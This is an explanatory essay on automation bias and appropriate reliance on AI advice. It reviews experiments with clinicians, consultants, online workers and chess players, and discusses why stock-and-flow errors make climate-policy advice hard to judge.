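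Inexperienced people are easier to mislead, but in two studies even the experts got more than half of cases wrong when the automated advice was wrong. Dratsch and others gave 27 radiologists an AI's scores for mammograms, some of them wrong. Wrong scores cut the accuracy of the least experienced from 80% to 20%, and that of the most experienced from 82% to 46%. In a study of heart traces by Bond and others, wrong automated diagnoses cut the accuracy of cardiology fellows from 85% to 42%, and that of other doctors from 86% to 27%.

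Kücking and others found that, among 210 nurses and doctors assessing wounds, those who saw more benefit in AI were more likely to agree with its errors. Some knowledge of AI doesn't necessarily prevent overreliance. In an experiment by Horowitz and Kahn with 9,000 people, those who knew a moderate amount about AI relied on it too much, those who knew very little tended to avoid it, and those who knew the most came closest to the right balance.

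Romeo and Conti searched for studies of automation bias and related errors, so their review is better evidence about what worsens overreliance than about how common it is. Three of the 35 studies still found no automation bias. In one of these, by Selten and others, 124 police officers judged crime scenarios with AI recommendations. All three found that people accepted advice when it matched what they already thought, and otherwise tended to resist it. Romeo and Conti respond that professionals may follow an AI they claim to distrust. In a study by Gaube and others, for example, radiologists rated the AI's advice lower than other doctors did but relied on it anyway.

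### Following too little

Many experiments that find strong automation bias use people with no stake in the task. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, who earn more by finishing quickly. The four that found no bias all used experts on tasks suited to their field. Three other studies that gave experts realistic tasks found only weak signs of bias. The survey attributes the bias to participants not checking the advice because they had no reason to.

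That is plausible, but a count of 13 studies can't show whether it is true, and the radiologists and cardiologists who lost half their accuracy were also experts doing realistic tasks. It is safer to conclude that results from online workers overstate how often professionals follow bad advice, by an amount that varies by task.

People also ignore good advice. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, had participants judge whether statements were true or false with the help of an AI that gave a probability. The AI was calibrated, meaning that of the statements to which it gave a 90% chance of being true, about 90% were true. Write *x* for the AI's probability and V(*x*) for the share of such statements that people judged correctly. Someone who simply went with the likelier answer would be right in a share max(*x*, 1 − *x*) of cases. When the AI was confident,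 people did significantly worse than that:

V(*x*) < max(*x*, 1 − *x*).

Agarwal and colleagues found that participants overruled a confident AI too often, almost entirely because they were overconfident in their own judgement. Participants gave the AI's figure itself about the right weight. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this did little harm.

The same people can rely on AI both too much and too little on the same task. In an experiment described in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75% of trials. Participants rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7% of all trials, a total of 30.5%.

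| Share of all trials | Followed the advice | Rejected the advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 54.2% | 20.8% |
| AI was wrong | 15.3% | 9.7% |

Participants accepted 61% of the wrong advice (15.3 out of 25) and rejected 28% of the right advice (20.8 out of 75). The rate of overreliance was higher, but needless rejections outnumbered mistaken acceptances because the AI was usually right. Participants relied on the AI appropriately in about 64% of trials, compared with the 75% they would have reached by following it every time.

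### When deference is a bias

The economist Jason Collins argues that following advice that is usually reliable need not be a bias. A little arithmetic supports him. Suppose a person and an AI answer the same yes-or-no question and disagree. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, the person in a share *h*, and their errors are independent, then

chance that the AI is right when they disagree = *p*(1 − *h*) / [*p*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *p*)].

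If an AI is right 90% of the time, a person is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent, the AI will be right in 75% of their disagreements on questions with two possible answers. A person who cannot tell which disagreements the AI is more likely to have wrong will be right most often by always following it. That person will accept every piece of wrong advice, an overreliance rate of 100%. A high overreliance rate therefore does not prove bias.

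Deference to AI advice is a bias when people give the advice more weight than is supported by the evidence they had or could reasonably have obtained. If that evidence favoured the advice and the case was an exception, they followed a reasonable policy that failed. An experimenter who knows the right answer can easily mistake such a failure for bias.

By this standard, the students whose adviser had been wrong four times give some of the clearest evidence of bias. They chose the adviser's answer more often than chance would explain. A strong enough belief in AI could survive four failures, since someone who started with the equivalent of nine good experiences and one bad one would still give the adviser a 9 in 14 chance of being right. But these students said that their adviser was often wrong, and on a two-choice question an adviser who is usually wrong is a reason to pick the other answer.

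The nurses and nursing students are another strong case because they could see the patient's signs and read them correctly when given no prediction. When a case is easy to judge unaided, those signs should count for more than the prediction. A sensible person still gives a warning tool some weight, so misleading predictions can reasonably have some effect.

The evidence of bias is much weaker for the pathologists. Rosbach and colleagues call the AI's influence on the pathologists' estimates an anchoring effect, a bias in which people stay too close to a number they have seen. They also note that moving about halfway towards independent, well-meant advice is generally rational. The pathologists moved roughly that far, and their average error fell. A further analysis found a stronger sign of bias: the AI still influenced their estimates when its advice was poor, though less strongly.

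Participants did not know that the advice was nearly always wrong, and chatbots do answer many questions about films correctly. The advice's error rate is therefore weak evidence for Marcoccia and colleagues' claim that deferring to it can't have been sensible. The effect of money is better evidence. When money was at stake, right answers rose from 11% to 16% in one experiment and from 7% to 14% in another, although the advice was the same. Some participants must therefore have ignored knowledge or doubts when no money was at stake. That is a reasonable way to save effort in an unpaid film quiz, but not when an official is planning a flood wall.

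The standard applies equally to people who follow AI advice too little. The fact-checkers were given a well-calibrated probability and overruled it because they overestimated their own judgement. This overconfidence is also a bias, and telling people who have it to be more sceptical of AI would make their decisions worse.

When a tool is used outside its scope, *p* in the formula is its accuracy on the new kind of case, and a good record on other cases may be poor evidence of that accuracy. Whether deferring to the tool is a bias then depends on what the user knew about its limits. The loan officer, for example, knew that the scoring system had little data on irregular incomes. If the supplier never explained those limits and checking wasn't practical, the fault lies with the supplier.

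## What people do when the case or the task is outside the AI's range

In most experiments so far, researchers deliberately gave participants wrong advice that they had chosen or written. A few researchers have instead measured how people use a working AI outside its range. Some kept the question the same but changed the cases, as a planner might by applying a flood model built for river towns to a port city. One large experiment changed the task, as an official might by asking a chatbot that is good at summarising reports to estimate the effect of a fuel tax.

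A user may not notice that a case is outside the AI's range, because the question looks the same as before. When the task itself is unfamiliar, the user knows it is new but not how well the AI can do it.

### Young defendants and short biographies

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, trained simple models on three datasets. The first model predicts whether a defendant released before trial will miss a court date or be arrested again. The second predicts whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. The third uses a short online biography to predict the person's profession from five options, including surgeon and teacher.

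To create out-of-distribution cases, the researchers left younger defendants or shorter biographies out of each model's training data. The pretrial model learned only from defendants aged 25 or over, the reoffending model only from those aged 26 or over, and the profession model only from biographies of at least 281 characters. The researchers looked for the splits that reduced the models' accuracy most, so a typical gap in training data would probably reduce accuracy less.

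For each set of records, 1,296 online workers judged ten cases from inside the model's range and ten from outside it. The table's figures for people come from those who worked without AI. Guessing would score 50% on the first two tasks and 20% on the third.

| Share of right answers | People, inside | AI, inside | People, outside | AI, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
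| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The pretrial model was little better than chance outside its range. The profession model also lost accuracy, but it was still eight percentage points more accurate than people, so users who kept following it on short biographies were usually right to do so. A model can be expected to make more errors on out-of-distribution cases, but users won't necessarily do better alone.

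On the two crime tasks, people's answers matched the model's about 10 percentage points less often outside the range than inside it. They also matched fewer of its wrong predictions, clearly for pretrial release and less consistently for reoffending. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may be better at catching an AI's mistakes on cases unlike its training data. On the profession task, overall agreement was less than four percentage points higher outside the range, and the difference was statistically significant in only one of the six participant groups.

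The drop in agreement with wrong predictions on the crime tasks may not reflect caution, because only three of the six groups saw the model's predictions while they judged the test cases. Of the other three, one had no AI at all and two had seen its predictions only during practice. The next table counts the groups in which agreement with wrong predictions was significantly lower outside the model's range.

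| | Groups that saw the predictions (of 3) | Groups that did not (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 3 | 3 |
| Reoffending | 1 | 2 |
| Profession | 0 | 1 |

The fall wasn't concentrated in the groups that saw the predictions. It should have been if caution had caused it, because people can't become warier of advice they never see. Perhaps people's own errors about young defendants overlapped less with those of a model trained only on older ones.

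In a hypothetical study, people who can't see the model's predictions give the same wrong answer as the model on 60% of its errors inside its range and 45% outside. For people who can see the predictions, the figures are 70% and 55%. Agreement with the errors is 15 points lower outside the range in both groups, but seeing the predictions raises it by 10 points both inside and outside, so the advice misleads people just as much outside the range.

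In the real data, people also overrelied on the AI in cases outside its range. On all three tasks, the answers of people who saw the AI's predictions matched more of the wrong ones than did the answers of people in most or all of the groups that did not see them. It is unclear whether this overreliance was any weaker than in familiar cases.

The rise in agreement on the profession task has a similar weakness as evidence. Liu and colleagues think people may have turned to the AI because a short biography gave them too little to go on. But people without AI did better on the short biographies than on the long ones, and their answers also matched more of the model's correct predictions, so some of the extra agreement probably came from people finding the right answer themselves.

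### More reliance where the model is worse

Chiang and Yin (2021) studied the same question in *You'd Better Stop!*, an experiment on covariate shift, a change in a model's inputs. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) report in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* that Chiang and Yin found people relied on the model more outside its range, where it was less accurate. Liu and colleagues mention a difference in design: Chiang and Yin's participants were aware of the shift.

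The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. "More reliance" can mean following more advice in total or accepting a larger share of the wrong advice, and a person can do the first without the second. Liu and colleagues also counted answers that matched the model's from people who had no advice. Still, if people rely on a model more when it performs worse, it would help to know why they did so in one study and apparently not in the other.

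One possible reason is that only some unfamiliar cases look odd. The crime tasks showed the defendant's age, but a 22-year-old defendant looks ordinary to anyone who doesn't know what data the model had. People can learn to recognise the cases a model handles well if something points them out. In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021), participants who saw a score for each input learned to do this fairly well, and did better with images than with readings of body movement. But visible cues can't be the whole explanation, because Chiang and Yin's participants reportedly knew about the shift and still relied on the model more.

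The results of Liu and colleagues don't fit well with another possible explanation, that people lean on the AI when they know little about the case themselves. On the crime tasks, people agreed with the AI less on unfamiliar cases, even though people working without it did worse on those cases. The profession task showed the opposite on both measures. People's beliefs about their own knowledge may matter more than the knowledge itself, but the accuracy figures don't measure those beliefs. Knowledge doesn't reliably prevent overtrust either. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) found in an experiment with 175 adults that people trusted wrong recommendations even on tasks they usually get right by themselves.

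Feedback could also affect how much people rely on a model, because users who learn the right answers can see it getting worse. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, participants learned the right answers only during practice, on six cases at most, so feedback cannot explain why agreement fell on the test cases. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) found that without feedback, people's reliance on a model depends on how often it agrees with them on the cases where they feel confident.

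This habit could produce both results. If a model's new errors contradict something people firmly believe, they will notice and rely on it less. Before the main experiment, Liu and colleagues asked 15 people to think aloud as they worked, and they tended to reject predictions whose stated reasons clashed with their intuitions. One thought a drug offence was too minor to suggest that a defendant would break the terms of release. If people have no firm opinion about the cases where the new errors fall, they have no reason to object, and the confidence they gained on familiar cases carries over. This is mostly the situation with an estimate of flooding in 2060. The explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it. A good test would vary how confident people are about the unfamiliar cases and include a group that never sees the advice.

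People do better when they can examine a model's behaviour before relying on it. Lai and colleagues asked 240 online workers to mark out where a model could be trusted to detect toxic comments. The workers searched a collection of comments and chose keywords, and the model would then act only on comments containing one of them. These rules raised the model's precision, the share of the comments it flagged that really were toxic. When the model had learned from the same community's comments, the combination beat both the model alone and keyword rules without a model. When the model had learned from different data, and so was far outside its range, the workers' rules still improved it, but keyword rules without a model did better than the two combined.

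### Which brand should the company back?

The best-known experiment on unfamiliar tasks took place in 2023 at Boston Consulting Group, a management consulting firm. Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested 758 of the firm's consultants, about 7% of those in non-managerial consulting roles. They use "jagged frontier" to mean the boundary between tasks where AI improves people's work and tasks where AI makes their work worse. The boundary is jagged because two tasks that seem equally hard to people can lie on opposite sides of it.

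The researchers split the consultants between two experiments. In each, some worked without AI, some could use GPT-4, and some could use GPT-4 after receiving videos and documents on writing good prompts. All had first done a similar task without AI to give a baseline.

In the first experiment, 385 consultants developed a new shoe through 18 tasks, such as proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. Earlier trials had shown that GPT-4 could produce useful answers to such tasks from simple prompts. Graders scored the work on a ten-point scale. The average was 4.4 for consultants without AI, 5.7 for those with GPT-4, and 5.9 for those with both GPT-4 and the training. Consultants with AI also completed more of the tasks and worked about 25% faster.

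The other 373 consultants advised the head of a fictional company on which of its brands had the most growth potential. They had a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed what the figures meant, and a reader who missed them would choose the wrong brand. The researchers designed the task so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion if a consultant simply pasted in the instructions, the data and the interviews.

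| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time spent | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the advice (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Together, the two groups with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than the group without it. Because the researchers assigned people at random, about 84.5% of each group would presumably have been right without AI. If so, at least one in six of the consultants who would have been right without AI gave the wrong answer with GPT-4, and more than one in four did with GPT-4 and training.

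This is a clear case of automation bias, even under the strict definition, which requires that the person could have recognised contrary evidence. The evidence was in the interview notes, and most consultants without AI found it. Lack of motivation is an unlikely explanation, because these were professionals doing work much like their own, and their performance could affect their bonuses. Nobody had to use the AI's answer, and most of those with access to it still chose the right brand.

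Consultants who received the training did slightly better than the other AI users on the shoe tasks but worse on the brand task, although the second difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The training taught them to get more out of GPT-4, and they spent about five minutes less on the brand task than those who had GPT-4 alone. They may have saved that time by checking less, but the experiment did not test this. Training in how to spot GPT-4's mistakes might have had a different effect.

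The last row of the table gives scores from graders who did not know the right answer and judged how clear, coherent and persuasive each recommendation was. Consultants with AI scored higher, even among those who chose the wrong brand. A chief executive reading these recommendations would have received more wrong ones from the consultants with AI and found them better argued. A senior official in a ministry who sees only the final briefing has the same problem.

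### One task on the far side

The finding that AI made consultants worse comes from the brand task alone, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues call "an inherent limitation". They chose the task because GPT-4 got it wrong, so the 19-point drop measures the harm on a task where the AI was known to fail, not the average effect of using AI on a new task.

The two experiments differed in the type of task as well as in the AI's ability. The shoe tasks mostly asked for ideas and writing, which graders scored by judgement, while the brand task had one right answer. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI helped people more with creating content than with making decisions, so the type of task may explain some of the contrast between the experiments. A stronger design would use many decisions that look alike to the consultants, with GPT-4 right on some and wrong on others.

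The brand task shows that skilled people can fail to notice when they have gone outside the AI's range. An AI's failure need not hurt users who recognise it, because they can ignore the answer and work alone, but many of these consultants did not recognise it.

### The boundary moves

Dell'Acqua and colleagues used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, which is now several generations old. They note that the frontier "is not fixed" and that a new model may bring any given task inside it. Their result can't show whether models from late 2026 would choose the right brand.

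The Remote Labor Index gives an idea of how fast the boundary can move. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, which clients had paid for, at least as well as a human professional. *Remote Labor Index*, by Mazeika and colleagues, introduced the benchmark in October 2025 and reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

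Someone who concluded in 2025 that AI agents could do almost no freelance projects was right, but holding the same belief a year later would lead them to reject a lot of good work. This underreliance may last, because a person who has stopped using a tool gets no feedback on it, and Biswas and colleagues found that people revise their beliefs about an AI too slowly even with constant feedback.

The new score does not show that AI can now do freelance work in general. The best model still fell short on nearly 59% of the projects, and Anthropic reported scores of about 21% for two other leading models, its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Switching models can therefore change whether the same task is within the AI's range.

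The boundary also moves at different speeds in different areas. Dell'Acqua and colleagues quote the AI developer Andrej Karpathy, who says that models become especially capable near subjects where training can reward verifiably correct answers. A client can at least inspect a finished freelance project, but nobody can yet verify an estimate of how a fuel tax will change emissions by 2060. Rapid progress on freelance projects is therefore only weak evidence of progress on long-range policy questions.

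A model's scope depends on tests, so it does not grow automatically when the model's abilities do. If a supplier replaces the model behind a ministry's chatbot, the ministry's old tests apply to a different model. The new model may be better at most tasks, but the ministry has to repeat the tests to find out whether it is better at the ones that matter to its work.

A chatbot's range can grow over time, whereas a specialised model can come to cover fewer cases. If nobody updates a flood model, even a familiar town can end up outside its range as the land and the climate change. A planner who judged both tools in 2023 could now be trusting the chatbot too little and the flood model too much.

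## Judgement and AI advice where actions have delayed effects

The consultants, nurses and fact-checkers in the earlier experiments dealt with separate cases, and the researchers knew the right answer to each. A climate ministry makes a series of decisions, each changing the conditions for the next, and finds out late, if at all, whether the advice it followed was good.

Suppose a ministry uses a chatbot to forecast the effect of an insulation subsidy. The chatbot predicts a 4% cut in emissions from heating, but the true effect is 2%. The ministry could discover the mistake by measuring emissions, but they also depend on the weather. If warm and cold winters typically move emissions up or down by 5%, a single year's figure is almost useless. Averaging over *n* years reduces this noise to about 5/√*n* per cent. The ministry would need 25 years of data for the gap of two percentage points between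 forecast and truth to be twice as large as the noise.

Even that calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the subsidy has its full effect in the first year and that the ministry knows what emissions would have been without it. Fuel prices or a recession could change emissions over the same period, and nobody can observe the same country without the subsidy. Researchers can sometimes build a comparison group, as Andersson did for Sweden's carbon tax, but only once they have years of results. A ministry that sees emissions falling too slowly will also probably raise the subsidy, leaving no record of what the original one would have achieved.

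### The bathtub

If outcomes come too late to expose bad advice, the user has to judge it beforehand. That requires some grasp of how quantities build up, which people often lack. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as the water in a bathtub, and flows are the rates at which it fills and drains:

next year's stock = this year's stock + inflow − outflow.

Suppose a tub holds 100 units, with 10 flowing in and 5 flowing out each year.

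| Inflow from now on | Change each year | Stock after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (held steady) | +5 | 200 |
| 8 | +3 | 160 |
| 5 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 | −2 | 60 |

If the inflow stays at 10, the stock keeps rising. To hold the stock steady, someone has to cut the inflow by half, to 5. If they cut it gradually, by 0.5 a year, the stock rises for ten more years and levels off at 127.5. An observer who expected the stock to fall along with the inflow would think for those ten years that the policy had failed. Starting the same cuts ten years later adds 50 units to the final stock, bringing it to 177.5.

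Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere behaves in much the same way. Emissions are the inflow, the oceans and plants are the drain, and the inflow is roughly twice the outflow. Unlike the drain in the table, the oceans absorb less each year once the concentration stops rising, so emissions must then keep falling just to hold the concentration level.

In a study published in 2007, John Sterman of MIT and Linda Booth Sweeney tested whether well-educated adults understand how emissions and removal of carbon dioxide affect its concentration in the atmosphere. They gave 212 MIT graduate students a plain description of the relationship, taken from a UN climate panel summary for policymakers. The students read that emissions were about double the rate of removal. They then saw a graph in which the concentration rises slowly to 400 parts per million and levels off by 2100, and had to draw the emissions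 and removal that would produce it.

In a correct drawing, emissions fall until they equal removal. 84% of the students drew paths that broke the rule of accumulation, and nearly two thirds thought the concentration could level off while emissions stayed above removal. Three fifths of the students had degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The typical mistake was to draw emissions that rose and levelled off just as the concentration did. Sterman calls this pattern matching, the assumption that a system's output should look like its input. The same habit leads people to think that a smaller budget deficit will reduce the national debt, but the debt falls only when the government runs a surplus.

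The error matters for policy because someone who thinks the concentration stops rising as soon as emissions stop rising will see little harm in waiting to act.

### How much of the error comes from the graph

The students may have understood how a bathtub fills and drains but had trouble drawing the graphs. In *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task format* (2012), Fischer and Degen tested this on 277 students and members of the public in Heidelberg. Some completed graphs in versions of the original task. Others answered multiple-choice questions in words, such as what to do with the tap to keep the water at its current level when the drain leaks.

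| Task | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Original format, with graphs | 16% |
| Graphs, with the starting stock and the full outflow line added | 40% |
| CO2 question in words | 70% |
| Piggy-bank question in words | 90% |
| Bathtub question in words | 98% |

Drawing the answer was an obstacle. When the stock had to stay level, most people could state in words that inflow must equal outflow, but only 35% drew this correctly. Another 22% drew inflow and outflow as parallel lines, which would mean a constant gap between them and a tub that keeps filling. Someone marking the original task would have concluded that those people did not understand accumulation.

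This reply makes the problem smaller but does not remove it. Even when the CO2 question was asked in words, 30% misjudged whether the stock would still rise after a cut in emissions. Fischer and Degen also expected fewer errors when the graph showed an inflow that moved in the opposite direction to the stock, since that should discourage pattern matching, but it made no difference. The improvement from 16% to 40% is hard to interpret because each version used a different story, such as members of a club or nuts collected by a squirrel, and some stories may be easier than others.

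Planners also rarely get to choose the easy format, because decision-support software usually presents charts and figures, the formats with which people did worst. A chatbot that explains the same result in a sentence about a bathtub might improve a planner's judgement more than a better chart would.

### A mistake that the user shares

A person can catch an AI's mistake only if they would not make it themselves. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and a user would get 75 right alone. If their errors are independent, the user would know the right answer to 7.5 of the AI's 10 mistakes on average, and could object to those. If the AI errs only on questions the user would also get wrong, the user can't catch any of its mistakes, even though both are as accurate as before.

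People and language models are likely to make some of the same mistakes about accumulation, because the models learn from text that people wrote, and some of those people believed that steady emissions mean a steady climate. A chatbot that repeats this error will sound sensible to a user who shares it. It may even gain the user's trust, since Lu and Yin found that people without feedback on a model's performance judge it by how often it agrees with them where they feel confident. A chatbot that gets the arithmetic right could lose trust for the same reason, because "halve emissions just to stop the rise" sounds extreme to someone who expects the climate to level off when emissions do.

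A simulation can resolve the deadlock because it subtracts outflow from inflow for every year and shows the result. Users can check this calculation without expert help, for example by setting inflow equal to outflow and seeing whether the line goes flat. They can't check the simulation's figures this way, so a sound simulation can correct their mistake about accumulation and still leave them trusting a wrong number. If the simulation assumes that the drain removes 5 units a year and the real drain removes 4, an inflow of 5 still adds a unit a year, and after 20 years the tub holds 120 units instead of 100.

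### Letting people try a policy first

En-ROADS is a climate simulator that runs in a web browser. Users change policies, such as the price of carbon, and see the effect on warming over the century. It makes no recommendations, so it is more a teaching tool than a source of advice. Sterman and others have argued for such tools on the grounds that experience of the real climate will come too late to learn from.

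*Interactive simulation with En-ROADS spurs climate action among decision-makers* (Rooney-Varga, Cheney and colleagues, 2026) surveyed participants before and after sessions with the simulator. According to Climate Interactive's *New Research* (2026), nearly 1,000 people took part in 37 sessions, including members of Congress, mayors, diplomats and senior executives. Afterwards, they knew more about which climate measures are effective, and felt more engaged and better able to act. An earlier study covered more than 1,200 people who played a mock climate summit built around En-ROADS. Climate Interactive's *New Study* (2025) reports that many of them later took real action on climate and credited the game for it, with effects lasting for months.

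Encouragingly, people with real power will sit through such a session and learn from it. But surveys before and after can't separate the simulator's effect from that of the rest of the session, including an enthusiastic host and a room full of interested colleagues. Climate Interactive also helps make En-ROADS, and Sterman co-wrote the 2026 study. An experiment in Germany with 271 members of the public included a control group, and the simulator also seemed to change beliefs there about the impact of measures such as carbon pricing.

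A participant may also learn which measures work without understanding accumulation. They may remember that a carbon price lowered the temperature line more than planting trees did, and still draw the wrong emissions path on the MIT task. For overtrust, the relevant test is whether people who have used the simulator are better at rejecting bad advice about a case they did not try in it.

### What tests of language models cover

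Researchers in system dynamics, the study of stocks, flows and feedback, have begun to test language models on the field's methods. *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (2025) noted that there were few ways to compare language models on this work and called for a standard set of tests. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) ranks models on two kinds of task. The first is turning a text into a causal loop diagram, whose arrows show which quantities raise or lower others. The second is discussing a simulation, which includes explaining behaviour that comes from feedback and finding errors in how someone built the simulation.

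The first task doesn't test understanding of accumulation, though the discussion task comes closer. A correct diagram of the bathtub has an arrow from the tap, marked as raising the water, and one from the drain, marked as lowering it. Those arrows are the same whether the tub is filling or emptying, because they don't show which flow is larger. A language model could draw every diagram correctly and still tell a minister that holding emissions steady will stabilize the climate.

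No published test seems to give language models the MIT task itself. A leading model of late 2026 would very probably pass it, since the task needs only a subtraction and its answer has been in print since 2007. A more useful test would not mention accumulation. A user might write that emissions stopped growing last year and ask for help with a speech announcing that the concentration will now level off. Okumura's experiment suggests that models could fail this test, because the models in it could explain a problem with causation but seldom raised it when the user wanted practical advice.

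### Blaming the wrong adviser

Delay also matters after a bad result, when the user has to work out which advice caused it. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with a naval battle game. Players had five aircraft and two AI advisers. One adviser recommended how many aircraft to use to defend the player's own carrier, and the other recommended how many to use to attack the enemy's. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes, then saw a final score. The analysis covers 26 people, who each played six games.

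Neither adviser was very good. The defence adviser tended to send several aircraft as soon as the enemy appeared, while players scored best when they waited and sent them out gradually. After a bad game, players who kept the same defensive strategy often switched from attacking early, as the attack adviser recommended, to attacking late, even though the timing of the attack affected their scores less than their defence did.

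Parakh and Feigh interpret this as misplaced blame caused by delayed feedback and the presence of two advisers. Their experiment can't establish either cause, because every player had both advisers and nobody played a version with immediate feedback. The delay was also mild, since a running score was on the screen throughout. The researchers inferred blame from what players changed, but a player may delay an attack to keep aircraft in reserve without blaming anyone. They asked players which adviser had been wrong but did not analyse the answers. The "best" strategy is only the one that scored highest in these games.

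A ministry faces a harder version of this difficulty because it gets only one result to learn from, whereas the players had six. If it follows one model on heating demand and another on the electricity grid, and the country runs short of power eight years later, officials will have to decide from that one result which model to distrust.

### Good moves that lead to bad games

Even correct advice can cause trouble in a sequence of decisions, because the person has to continue from the situation it leads to. Chess is convenient for studying this because computers play far better than people and researchers can measure the quality of every move. In a 2025 working paper, *Action vs. attention signals for human-AI collaboration*, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues had about 300 players from 55 countries, 36 of them with official master titles, play full games. At critical moments, the AI showed the best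 move in some games and only warned that the moment was important in others. In the rest, it gave no help.

Players who saw the best move played better at that moment, but on the moves that followed, without help, they made more mistakes and took longer to decide. The researchers call this the "uncharted waters" effect. A warning alone improved the immediate move less, but players then played the following moves better. Both kinds of help were better than none, despite the later mistakes. Strong players got over 70% of the benefit of a recommended move from the warning alone, while weaker players gained less from it and often needed the move itself.

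One explanation is that people make less effort. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* quotes a participant who admitted, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." Another is that the best move for a computer can lead to a position that only a computer can handle.

A second chess study isolates that possibility. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, start from the way a chess program chooses a move:

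best move = the *a* that maximises Q(*s*, *a*).

In chess, *s* is the position and Q(*s*, *a*) is the expected result after the move *a*, which depends on who plays the rest of the game. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, assumes near-perfect play. Narayanan and colleagues trained a model on 256 million positions from online games to estimate Q for a human of a given rating, and recommended the move that maximised this estimate instead of Stockfish's.

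Twenty players recruited from chess clubs each played out 30 positions. In each position the first move had already been made, and it was either Stockfish's choice, the human-based model's choice, or a typical human move. Players rated below 2000, the level of a strong club player, won significantly more often after the human-based model's move than after either of the others. Its advantage over Stockfish's move was more than 35 percentage points for the weakest players, but there was no difference between the two for the strongest.

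All the players took over from a move they had not chosen, so laziness cannot explain these results, and the positions themselves must have been harder. But the researchers had picked positions where they expected a gap of at least 20 points, so the results show how large the effect can be rather than its usual size. In a simulation with 500,000 ordinary positions, the human-based choice beat Stockfish's by just over 2 points for players rated 800 and by about 0.3 points for those rated 2400. Stockfish's moves became the better choice once the AI was making more than about half of the moves for players rated 800, or more than about 5% for those rated 2400.

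Delayed effects complicate the idea of appropriate reliance. Earlier experiments calculated rates of overreliance and underreliance on the assumption that each piece of advice is either right or wrong. In chess, a move that is right for a master can be wrong for a beginner, who may lose by accepting "right" advice from Stockfish.

An AI might recommend a carbon price that rises every year for thirty years. This would cut emissions by 60% if every government keeps to the schedule, but by only 15% if the next government freezes the price. A stricter building code would cut them by 35% whoever is in power. If *q* is the chance of a freeze, the expected percentage cut from the carbon price is 60 − 45*q*, which exceeds 35 only when *q* is below about 56%. An AI that assumes every government will keep to the schedule will recommend the carbon price whatever *q* is. Its advice could be bad even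 if it correctly forecasts the effect of following the schedule. To discover this, a minister would have to ask what it assumed about later governments.

### Fighting a simulated wildfire

The experiment closest to managing a natural resource with an AI's help is a game about a forest fire. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, had 1,600 people play 16,000 rounds of it. The forest is a grid of 100 squares, some burning. At each step the player puts out one burning square, and the fire may spread from the others to their neighbours. A poor early choice can therefore cause many squares to burn later.

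The AI did not advise the players. It scored each possible choice from 0 to 1 and removed those that were too far below the best. Apart from a little random variation, a choice stayed available if

its score ≥ the best score − ε.

Players could put out any burning square when ε was 1, but had to do what the AI preferred when it was 0. At the best setting, around 0.1, they had a few good options and did about 30% better than people playing freely, on a measure based on how many squares caught fire. They also did about 2% better than the AI alone, which was itself far better than unaided people.

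So people can improve the results of an AI that is better than they are, even when decisions build on one another, and they don't need to know when to trust it. The system does this by preventing them from rejecting its judgement, which is safe only while that judgement is sound. Straitouri and colleagues trained the AI on the same game that people played. If the wind had started to carry the fire further than in training, the AI might have removed the best choice, and a player who saw the danger could not have picked it. The game also shows the fire spreading after every step, so players see the effects of their choices with very little delay.

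### An experiment with a simulated climate

Experiments that give people AI advice while they run a simulated climate policy are hard to find. One would need little more than the bathtub model, in which emissions add to the greenhouse gases in the atmosphere and natural processes remove them. Participants could govern an imaginary country for sixty years in twelve turns, choosing its emissions each turn. They would pay for every cut and, twenty years later, for the damage caused by the concentration of greenhouse gases.

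One group would have an adviser that accounts for accumulation correctly. A second would have one that makes the pattern-matching error and recommends holding emissions steady to stop the concentration rising. A third would have no adviser, since many of the MIT students would have held emissions steady without any advice. Everyone would commit to a choice before seeing any advice, to show whether the advice changed their minds.

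To test the effect of delay, half of each group would see the concentration after every turn and the other half only twenty years later. If delay makes bad advice harder to notice, the second half should follow the flawed adviser for longer. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between acceptance rates of 60% and 45% requires about 170 people on each side of the comparison. That is far fewer than played the wildfire game, so some participants could be officials.

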